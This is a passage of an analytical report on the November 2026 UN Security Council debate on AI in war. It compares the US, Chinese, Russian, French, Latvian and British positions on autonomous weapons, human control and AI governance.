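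| Set and enforce limits on military technology, including AI that advises on targets | Spoljaric | Checks that an officer must make before acting on the software's advice |
| Leave the use of nuclear weapons to humans alone | Guterres | A commitment that also deals with AI in warning systems |
| Build confidence between rivals | Guterres | A particular measure, such as a channel for reporting accidents |
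| Agree on baselines and tests for frontier AI | Guterres | Independent oversight of the state's own companies |

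## What did the United States and China say?

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must stay under human control and that states must not use a technological lead to violate other countries' sovereignty. The available accounts of his speech do not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty. No text of a US statement at the debate is available. The documented US position comes from other meetings, including President Trump's talks with President Xi in Shenzhen a few days earlier. A member of Trump's cabinet said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

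### No US text from the debate

The United States probably spoke at the debate, since it almost always speaks at the Council's open debates. But Global Issues included no American remarks in its report from the day, and no transcript or press release is available, so it is unclear who spoke, what they argued and whether they mentioned military AI, autonomous weapons or international rules. The UN streamed the debate and publishes a verbatim record of every public Council meeting, so this should eventually be easy to check.

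Older speeches are a poor guide to the November statements. US officials had mostly talked to the Council about AI in general, whereas Latvia invited them to this debate to discuss drones, peacekeeping and mediation. The Shenzhen talks had also just led to an understanding with China, which an American diplomat might have offered as a model for other countries or left out.

### What US officials said in 2025 and 2026

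Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at South Korea's AI debate in September 2025. He said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and he put more faith in free citizens and sovereign nations than in bureaucratic management. His argument was about institutions and leaves open which weapons, if any, the United States would agree to limit.

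Trump had sounded friendlier to arms control the day before. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using an AI system for verification. But the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it would give up little by enforcing that ban, whereas it is investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

The administration kept to this line in 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a summit in Washington that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September France convened a Council meeting on the risks of the most capable AI systems, where the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments to set safeguards. Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were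 no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Two months later the United States opposed a Russian resolution on AI that 79 countries supported. Antipov (2026) covers the dispute in *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных. Россия и США поспорили в ООН*.

Kratsios did not reject dialogue, but he warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The same article describes a narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States made with China that month. So the administration will discuss AI with other countries, and even make deals with its main rival, but it doesn't want an international body with authority over American AI.

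This objection applies only weakly to a treaty on autonomous weapons. A CCW protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and it wouldn't need a new agency to supervise American companies. The United States relies on other arguments against such a protocol.

### Why the United States prefers voluntary guidelines

The United States had asked the Geneva conference for voluntary guidelines. *Nearly 100 Countries Called For Imminent Regulation Of 'Killer Robots.'* (International Business Times, 2026) attributed the weak result partly to US opposition.

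American diplomats have argued for years that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that autonomy could make the law easier to obey. For example, a missile that can recognise its target might turn away if it detects a bus instead of a launcher, which an unguided shell can't do. The diplomats worry that a treaty written now would ban weapons that could save civilians later.

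That is a reasonable argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but most supporters of a treaty would allow a weapon like this missile under certain conditions. The argument also depends on each army testing its weapons in realistic settings and honestly reporting the results, which other countries seldom see.

The United States has been closer to the treaty's supporters on substance than its votes suggest. In 2023, under President Biden, it joined several allies in proposing draft articles in Geneva that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. For other autonomous weapons, the articles listed precautions such as limits on targets, duration and area. The expert group's later drafts contain much the same ideas. The United States also voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, but against the 2026 one.

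It isn't clear that the Trump administration wants voluntary rules either. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China declined. The United States may have objected to the declaration's wording rather than to voluntary rules in general, since it launched a voluntary declaration in 2023 that more than 50 countries endorsed. Still, its refusal to sign in Spain makes its call for guidelines in Geneva less convincing.

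### What the Pentagon requires of an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Judgment" is a looser requirement than "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that people don't have to control a weapon manually if they make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. An officer could therefore exercise judgment by deciding which valley to attack and when, and let a drone choose which truck to hit.

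The directive's requirements are stricter than that phrase. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's instructions. Lawyers must review it. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.

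Under the directive, a drone that hunts for rocket launchers over a valley for six hours would need approval from senior officials, who could refuse if it often mistook farm vehicles for launchers. If they approved it, the army could use it without anyone approving each target. The directive sets no maximum flight time, and it doesn't forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people, though the Red Cross would.

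Guns that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

Defenders of the directive can say that it does much of what a treaty would do and already applies to the world's most powerful armed forces. But it is an internal rule that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress or any other country, and the Pentagon decides whether a weapon meets the directive's requirements.

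The Pentagon has also resisted limits from its suppliers. In early 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. As in Geneva, US officials argued that existing law should be the limit.

### Fu Cong's statement

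Fu Cong spoke mostly about technology in general and only briefly about weapons. He told the Council that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or make conflicts worse, depending on whether people use and govern them responsibly. The fullest available account is *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

Fu said that states should ensure AI always remains under human control. He made the point while discussing risks that arise within AI systems or from their use, just before he turned to terrorists and disinformation. He may therefore have been thinking of an AI system that escapes its operators' control at least as much as of a drone that picks its own targets. He didn't say who must be in control or when.

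He was more pointed about power between states, saying that China opposes any country's use of a "technological advantage" to infringe another's sovereignty or interfere in its internal affairs, according to the English account in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He didn't name a country, but the United States is the most likely target. China regards Taiwan as an internal affair, so it could apply this principle to American drones sold to the island. China's neighbours could also apply it to China. The Philippines, for instance, might object to Chinese drones over waters that both countries claim.

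Fu also asked countries to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to slow China's military use of AI. China says the restrictions also hold back ordinary development, and Fu linked this complaint to poorer countries' need to catch up.

Both sides' arguments have merit. The same chip can train a model that reads medical scans or one that finds targets, so a ban aimed at an army will also affect hospitals, and a country that sells the chip can't be sure what the buyer will do with it. China also cites national security for its own export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and magnets.

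Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, under a framework with broad support. The two countries differed most clearly on this point. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise reported that China did not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, while the United States rejected global controls.

China would keep a lot of power under such an arrangement because it could block decisions in both the Security Council and the CCW. It has also worked outside the UN. In September, Fu invited other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body set up in Shanghai on China's initiative.

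Fu said that technology had greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it. He argued that the more urgent a situation looks, the more calmly governments should behave, so that diplomacy has time to work.

For example, suppose a general learns from software that a neighbouring country is moving missile launchers towards the border. Ten years ago, analysts might have needed a day to work this out, and diplomats could have used that day to ask the neighbour for an explanation. If the general now gets the warning in a minute, along with a list of launchers to destroy, he may feel he has to strike before they fire, even though they may only be going to an exercise.

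The advice is good but hard to follow when each side fears the other won't follow it. Governments could make restraint easier with the sort of confidence-building measures Guterres asked for, such as a hotline. Xinhua did not report that Fu proposed any such measure. A general rule of delay wouldn't always work, since a ship's crew can't wait for diplomats when a missile is ten seconds away.

### What Fu said about military AI in September

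Xinhua's accounts contain no reference to autonomous weapons, a treaty or the Geneva talks. They are summaries by a state agency, and no full text from China's UN mission is available, so Fu may have addressed these subjects. But Xinhua would probably have reported a call for a treaty or a rejection of one.

Fu had been more specific two months earlier, at the French meeting on 23 September. He asked states to be cautious about military AI, to avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation, and to ensure that humans always have the final power to decide. He also opposed using military AI for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

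A "final decision" is a more demanding requirement than "human control". If it means the decision to hit a particular truck, it would rule out the drone over the valley, but if it means the decision to send the drone, it would permit almost everything armies want to build. In Xinhua's report, Fu didn't say which he meant.

At the September 2025 debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had used stronger language, saying that countries must strictly keep to the "peaceful utilization" of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China clearly doesn't treat this as excluding all military AI, though that is its literal meaning, because three weeks earlier it had displayed new combat drones and other unmanned weapons at a parade in Beijing.

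### China's "unacceptable" autonomous weapon

China has said much more about autonomous weapons in Geneva. It defined them in a 2018 paper for the CCW's expert group, and in 2022 it used the same definition to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it thought states should prohibit. Under this definition, the weapons have five basic features, which the table applies to the drone over the valley.

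| Feature | What it means | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task | Probably, if nobody supervises it after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon starts, nobody can stop it | No, if an operator can call it back |
| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills and injures whatever the conditions or targets | No, if it attacks only vehicles resembling launchers |
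| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and gains abilities that people didn't expect | No, if its software doesn't change in flight |

If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, which is the natural reading, China's ban would cover very little. An army is unlikely to want a weapon that it can't stop, that attacks everything and that keeps changing its own behaviour, because it would be as dangerous to the army's own soldiers as to the enemy.

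Small changes to the drone wouldn't bring it under the ban. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that drones often lose contact with their operators. A drone that lost contact might be impossible to stop, but it would still look only for launchers and wouldn't learn. Even a drone that targeted soldiers could fall outside the ban if it told them apart from civilians.

China calls even a highly autonomous weapon "acceptable" if people always keep it under control, can suspend it at any time, and can use it in line with humanitarian law. Many weapons fit neither this definition nor China's definition of "unacceptable". Nobody can suspend the jammed drone, so it isn't acceptable, but it doesn't count as unacceptable either. A treaty would need a rule for these cases, which armies are most likely to argue about.

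A narrow ban could still be worth having. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and agreement was easier because nobody had much to give up. A ban on weapons that nobody can stop might work the same way, and would at least require designers to include an off switch. But it would be much narrower than the treaty Guterres and the Red Cross want.

China has also distinguished between using a weapon and developing it. In April 2018, its delegation in Geneva said it supported a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but did not propose banning their development. Under such a protocol, a country could build and stockpile these weapons, and in a war it might leave the treaty to use them.

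So China can truthfully say it supports a ban while giving up hardly any weapon it is likely to want. This may be why it attracted less criticism than the United States after the Geneva conference. EU diplomats did not list China among the countries that had resisted binding rules there, although it had little need to object while Russia was doing so.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the week of the Geneva conference, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On Friday 20 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters).

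Bessent's words could describe a broad agreement or a much narrower one. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that "SI" makes. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length, adding that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". An attack by one drone on one truck involves a military decision, but few people would call it a major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes the understanding as covering major actions, and notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

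"SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The term makes the agreement's reach even less certain. A drone can recognise a truck with fairly simple software that nobody would call superintelligent. If the agreement covers only the most capable systems, it might apply to an AI that plans a whole campaign but not to most of the autonomous weapons that states were discussing in Geneva.

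Others described the talks more vaguely. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Fu made the same general point to the Council a few days later. The quoted remark is about AI as a whole, so it doesn't confirm Bessent's more specific claim about military decisions.

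Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. There is therefore no agreed wording on what makes an action "major", on who has to be involved and when, or on software that only recommends targets. There is also no published way for either country to check on the other. Bessent doesn't run the armed forces, so an order from the Pentagon or its Chinese counterpart would be much better evidence that the understanding had changed anything.

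On the day of Bessent's interview, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The two positions are compatible. The Pentagon can say that a human is already involved whenever a commander decides to launch a weapon, and China can say that it accepts only weapons under human control. Both could keep the promise made in Shenzhen without changing any weapons, whereas a treaty would define the terms and allow other countries to hold both governments to them.

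An unwritten understanding can still be useful, because the United States and China are the two countries most likely to fight a war with advanced AI on both sides. Their officials could build on it in the talks on AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September. But their 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons was stronger, because both governments included it in their published accounts of Xi's meeting with President Biden.

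## What did Russia say?

Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the UN Charter and existing international law remain relevant despite new technology, and that AI cannot replace people in making decisions. The published excerpts of his speech do not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, which Russia had helped block in Geneva three days earlier. On the same day, Russia won a vote in a General Assembly committee on a resolution about civilian AI, despite American objections.

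### Nebenzya's statement

The Russian mission posted the speech on its website, and Lenta.ru's *Небензя подчеркнул актуальность опор международной безопасности* (2026) quotes part of it. Nebenzya said the main pillars of international security remain relevant even though technology has changed radically. He named the UN Charter, international law, humanitarian law, the responsibility of states, political settlement of conflicts and multilateral cooperation as these pillars.

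Russia called these pillars relevant, which is weaker than calling them sufficient. Supporters of a treaty also think humanitarian law is relevant, since their proposals build on it, so the quoted words do not rule out new rules. But Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing law is enough, and diplomats who had sat through the all-night session there probably understood the speech to mean the same.

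Nebenzya said that using AI in a conflict does not free states from their duty to protect civilians, according to Izvestia's *Небензя предупредил об опасности передачи военных решений ИИ* (2026). Guterres and Spoljaric said much the same about accountability. Like China's ambassador, Nebenzya apparently did not specify which decisions people must make or when.

It was awkward for Russia to cite the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against another country's territory. In March 2022, the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of the Charter.

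Nebenzya also said that AI, unmanned systems and modern data processing cannot build bridges between the parties to a conflict. Recent history in Ukraine partly supports him. From 2014, international monitors flew drones over the front line in the east and recorded thousands of ceasefire violations. The recordings did not make either side stop shooting, but they gave negotiators facts that neither army controlled, which is useful to a mediator. The monitoring ended in 2022, after Russia refused to extend it.

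Earlier in November, according to Lenta.ru, Nebenzya said that Russia would not agree to freeze the conflict in Ukraine and that a settlement must remove its "root causes". So by "political settlement" he does not mean an early ceasefire.

A warning about armed groups is harder to attribute. Channel Five's *Россия предупредила ООН об угрозе применения искусственного интеллекта в войнах* (2026), a Russian television report, said that "our diplomats" had warned of unpredictable consequences if radicals got access to these technologies, but it did not name or quote Nebenzya. The warning is plausible whoever gave it, because small groups can easily get such weapons.

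### The school in Minab

In its own introduction to the report, Channel Five also said that harmful examples of AI in war already existed, and that the best known was an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. None of the published excerpts of Nebenzya's speech mention Minab, so there is no good reason to attribute the example to him.

The strike hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces at fault. They had been attacking an Iranian naval base next to the school, and outdated intelligence still showed the school building as part of the base.

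Calling Minab an example of what AI does in war goes beyond the evidence, because the preliminary findings did not establish that AI had picked the school. American commanders acknowledged using AI in the campaign to sort through large amounts of data, so software may have processed the same outdated record, but that is a guess.

AI could easily make this kind of mistake worse, though. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks. Software can put it on a target list within a second, and an officer who checks the list against the same database will find that it matches. Someone who looked at a recent satellite photograph might notice a playground. Faster software and an officer's approval don't help much if nobody checks a separate source like that.

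A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike either, because people had set the target before anyone fired. Minab is better evidence for Spoljaric's concern about how armies choose and verify targets.

### Russia's case against binding rules

Russia argues that humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons and needs no additions. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that it opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium on developing these weapons. In a 2017 paper for the Geneva talks, it complained that states were discussing weapons nobody had built yet and could not easily separate military autonomy from civilian uses of the same technology.

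The complaint about timing is much weaker than it was, because drones that can follow a target after losing contact with their operators are now in use in Ukraine, and the Geneva expert group agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in September 2026.

Russia welcomed that agreement. At a Council meeting on AI that France convened later that month, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said the group's report contained a working definition, common understandings on how humanitarian law applies and parameters for human control (RAPSI, *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026)). He took this as proof that the group worked and said undermining it would be unwise. He did not mention that Russia and the United States had spent the session weakening the text.

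Repkin also objected to France's concept note for dealing with AI only as a source of risk. He said the technology had advantages in reliability, safety and speed, and that human control was the main way to reduce its dangers. But each state, in his account, decides for itself what form that control takes. He listed some possibilities:

- making the system more reliable and resistant to faults
- reducing the types of target it may attack
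- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates
- intervening in time and switching it off

The Red Cross or another supporter of the treaty could have written most of this list. Reliability is the exception, because a drone that works perfectly may still be beyond anyone's control after launch.

Russia and its critics agree on many of the measures but not on whether a state may choose among them. For example, two armies might want to send autonomous drones over the same valley. One might allow a twenty-minute flight over an empty battlefield. The other might allow six hours over a road full of refugees and argue that an excellent camera makes up for the added risk. Under Russia's approach, both could say they had provided for human control, and neither would have to tell other countries what it had decided.

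More than 100 states reply that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarised. Existing law, for instance, does not settle how long before an attack a commander may make the decision and still be in control. Russia could answer that a fixed limit of, say, one hour would be too long in a town and needlessly short at sea. That would be a reason to draft the rule carefully or set different limits for different places, but it doesn't show that each army should set its own.

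Campaigners also object to the delay. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, as saying that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield and that putting off a binding instrument endangered civilians. Others spoke of an approaching "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb (Euronews, *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms*, 2026). The comparison overstates how sudden the change will be, because armies are adding autonomy to their weapons gradually, through software updates. This gradual pace also makes it easier for governments to keep saying that it is too early for rules.

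### Russia's own drones

The published excerpts of Nebenzya's speech do not mention Russia's own use of drones or AI. Global Issues quoted no state on the subject in its report that day, and no account of a Russian reply to criticism in the chamber is available.

A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians with drones in Ukraine's Kherson region. The operators watched their victims through the drones' cameras before dropping explosives on them. Russia denies targeting civilians and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

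These attacks challenge the view that human control is enough. A person chose each victim and could have called off each attack, so the drones would have met almost any standard for human control. The operators' actions were already illegal, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover drones that people steer. Russia could use this to argue that states should enforce existing law, but not while it rejects the commission's findings.

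Russia is also working on drones that need less steering. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. The service is not a neutral source, but it had examined the drone's components. If its description is right, the rules Russia opposes would apply to a weapon Russia already has.

### Why Russia doesn't want the Council to handle AI

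At the September meeting, Repkin objected to the Council dealing with AI at all. He said Western countries dominate the Council and want to consolidate their lead in the technology, so they were likely to impose a "narrowly self-interested" approach on everyone else. He also argued that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats for the Global South to be properly heard.

Russia had said similar things before. At a Council meeting in December 2024, it warned against West-led rules, according to the UN press release *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Other states also have doubts about the Council. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described UN members as divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

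Repkin was right about representation on the Council. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America make up nearly three quarters of the UN's membership but hold only eight of the Council's 15 seats in 2026. His claim that the West could impose its approach is much weaker. The United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia have only six of the nine votes a resolution needs, and Russia could veto it anyway.

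Russia has less power over what the Council discusses, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. France, Greece and Latvia all held meetings on technology during their presidencies in the autumn of 2026. Such meetings can't bind Russia, but they draw press attention to its drones and its votes in Geneva. That attention may explain Russia's objection better than any fear of being outvoted.

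Repkin wanted specialised bodies to do the work instead. He wanted a new UN forum on information security, the Global Mechanism, to deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the expert group in Geneva to deal with military AI. He also accused Western states of bypassing such bodies by holding closed summits on the responsible military use of AI without inviting most developing countries. The accusation has some basis, since 85 countries attended the summit in Spain in February 2026, fewer than half of the UN's members.

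But the Geneva group is not fully inclusive either, as the table shows.

| Forum | Who can decide | How | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 members | Nine votes and no veto | It should not lead on AI |
| CCW in Geneva | 128 parties | Consensus | Talks on autonomous weapons should stay there |
| General Assembly, on autonomous weapons | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Voted against the 2026 resolution |
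| General Assembly, on civilian AI | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Proposed a resolution of its own |

If inclusiveness were Russia's main concern, it would want the General Assembly, where every country has a vote, to discuss autonomous weapons. Repkin also set the conditions that talks proceed by consensus and be between states. Consensus gives Russia a veto in Geneva. The condition about states fits what Russia did there on 16 November, when it held up the conference's first day over the rights of observers (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)).

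### The AI resolution Russia carried

Russia did not insist on consensus for its own draft resolution on AI governance, which the General Assembly's Second Committee, its economic and financial committee, approved on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

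The draft supports the UN's independent scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It calls for wider access to computing power and training data, and for states to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from a few countries and corporations, as quoted in RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026).

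The sixth paragraph caused much of the dispute. It recognises that open-source software, open models and open data can strengthen a country's digital sovereignty. Anybody can download an open model and run it on their own computers. A health ministry could use one to read X-rays without sending patients' records to a foreign company, although it would still need the hardware and expertise to run it.

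According to Antipov, the United States said the draft broke with "technological neutrality", the principle that governments shouldn't favour one kind of technology over another. It also thought the draft put self-reliance ahead of access to a wide choice of products and partners. Britain argued that each country should decide for itself which models suit it. Both countries objected to writing selected results of the first Global Dialogue into a resolution, and the EU, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan worried about reopening or duplicating what the UN had already agreed. China supported the draft.

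The American objection has some merit, but the paragraph is mild. It says open technology can help, depending on a country's conditions and priorities, and it contains no call to avoid American products. American companies sell access to many of the leading closed models, so the United States also has a commercial reason to object to the wording.

Chumakov presented the vote as a victory over Western resistance, but it was a fairly narrow one. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the draft, which passed because abstentions don't count. Four weeks earlier, 163 countries had backed the autonomous weapons resolution that Russia opposed.

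The draft explicitly excludes military uses of AI, so it does not conflict with Russia's position in Geneva. The exclusion is hard to apply, because an army can download an open model as easily as a hospital can. The radicals Russian diplomats reportedly warned about that day can download one too. Russia could reply that such groups can already get simple targeting software, and that poorer countries shouldn't lose useful technology because of them. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

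## What did Latvia and other European states say?

France's ambassador told the Security Council, almost certainly in the debate of 24 November 2026, that decisions about human life, war and peace must stay under human control. This was the clearest European statement on human control. Latvia's president also gave a national statement, which his office published in Latvian. No text of a British or European Union statement at the debate is available.

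At other meetings, European governments were divided over a treaty on autonomous weapons. The table lists their documented positions and the occasion for each. France's is the only one that probably comes from this debate.

| Government | Position | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Agree on guiding principles for military AI without halting progress | Security Council, September 2025 |
| France | Keep decisions about life, war and peace under human control | Security Council, November 2026 |
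| United Kingdom | Resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons | Geneva, November 2026 |
| Denmark and Greece | Endorsed voluntary commitments on military AI | US-led declaration, 2023 |
| European Union | Set global rules for AI, with a central role for the UN | General Assembly, September 2026 |
| Ukraine | Set global rules for AI in weapons | General Assembly, September 2025 |
| Austria, Belgium and Ireland | Negotiate a draft protocol within a year | Geneva, November 2026 |

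### Latvia

Rinkēvičs opened his national statement by thanking Guterres for his address. There is no English text or press account of Rinkēvičs's statement, so Latvia's views on military AI are easier to trace through its earlier statements.

On 28 October Rinkēvičs joined an online meeting of leaders about cooperation on AI safety. He stressed the risks that AI may pose to democracy and to the information people receive, according to a notice from his office (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, *Valsts prezidents uzsver mākslīgā intelekta iespējamos riskus informatīvajai telpai un demokrātijai*, 2026). Disinformation is a sensitive subject in Latvia, where about a third of the population speaks mainly Russian at home and the authorities have banned Russian television channels since 2022.

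Latvia's foreign minister had been more specific about war at South Korea's AI debate the year before. Braže (2025) said in *Statement by H.E. Minister of Foreign Affairs of Latvia, Baiba Braže* that AI could help a country defend itself, as it was helping Ukraine, or be part of an aggressor's arsenal, as in Russia's case. She wanted the UN to make the technology safer but said "we should not halt the progress".

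Braže wanted countries to agree on principles for the "safe, legal, and ethical use" of AI by armed forces, and to stop terrorists, criminals and aggressors from misusing the technology. Her speech did not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty. Principles are usually voluntary, so her request was closer to a code of conduct than to the treaty Guterres wants, though a government could support both.

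Her distinction between defender and aggressor is hard to turn into a rule about weapons. The UN Charter determines which side may lawfully use force, but international humanitarian law applies equally to both sides, so civilians keep their protection even if their government started the war. A treaty that banned drones from choosing their own targets would normally bind every member, including one defending itself. A government that shares Braže's view will therefore want to know whether Russia would join and comply.

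Latvia also has a practical interest in drones. Since 2024, Latvia and the United Kingdom have led a coalition of countries that supplies them to Ukraine. In September 2024, a Russian attack drone carrying explosives crashed in eastern Latvia.

### France

France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, argued that AI should meet the same political, legal and moral requirements as other human activities. This account of his speech comes from *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle* (Kilani, 2026), which a Moroccan news site published the day after the debate.

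Bonnafont spoke about Ukraine and Sudan, where massive drone attacks threaten civilians and the infrastructure they depend on. He also warned that AI could automate and intensify cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that countries were competing for the scarce natural resources needed to develop AI. He was worried about the use of AI to design ballistic missiles in the Middle East.

Human control would do little about that last danger, because an engineer who asks an AI model for help with a rocket motor is in full control of the decision to build it. Limiting what the model will help with, or who can use it, would be more useful. The Council meeting France had convened on 23 September came closer to this subject, as it dealt with malicious use of the most capable models and a possible loss of control over them.

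At that meeting France's foreign minister, Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua reported.

According to Kilani, Bonnafont likewise wanted a stronger international *encadrement* of AI in general. The French word can mean regulation or a looser framework, so it's unclear from the word alone whether France was asking for binding rules.

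France has been more exact about autonomous weapons elsewhere, dividing them into two classes that its defence ethics committee set out in 2021. France says it will not use "fully" autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules for attacking or act without any human assessment of the situation. It accepts "partially" autonomous weapons under certain conditions. With these, a commander first assesses the situation and then lets the machine find and attack targets within limits of time and place.

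The drone searching a valley for rocket launchers would probably be partially autonomous under this definition, even if nobody approved the individual targets. The commander would have studied the valley, decided that launchers were a lawful target and set the length of the flight.

France would lose little from a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Florence Parly, then its armed forces minister, said in 2019 that such weapons had no operational value for a state whose forces respect international law. The conditions on partially autonomous weapons would matter much more for the valley drone. In Geneva, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, according to the EU diplomats who spoke to Politico. If the ban were binding and the conditions voluntary, each army could still choose to let the drone fly for six hours above a road full of refugees. It is unclear from the diplomats'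 account which parts France wanted to make binding.

This put France between the treaty's strongest supporters and its opponents. *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from the Paris think tank Ifri, examined how much room for manoeuvre France had as the Geneva conference approached.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has long argued that humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons well enough. It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the Pentagon's "judgment", this could allow a person to make the important decisions before launch and let the drone choose which particular truck to attack.

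In December 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the UK government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged ministers to help bring about an effective international instrument. The government declined to adopt a definition, partly because it thought one could hinder policy. That refusal is harder to defend now that the expert group in Geneva has agreed on a definition.

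British ministers are more willing to regulate AI outside the armed forces. At the French meeting in September, Foreign Secretary Miliband said that governments must ensure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent. According to Xinhua, he also said that countries would get the technology's full benefits only once regulation was in place.

Another minister, Chris Elmore, spoke at Greece's Council debate on maritime security on 29 October. He warned that uncrewed weapons are becoming easier to get for states and armed groups that want to threaten shipping. He asked for rigorous testing, better cyber defences and tougher infrastructure, and said states must uphold international law, above all the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. *UK Sets Out Three Priorities for Emerging Technologies in Maritime Security* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of his speech, mentions no proposal for new law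 on weapons.

Elmore did welcome the first global framework for remotely controlled and autonomous commercial ships, which the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted in 2026.

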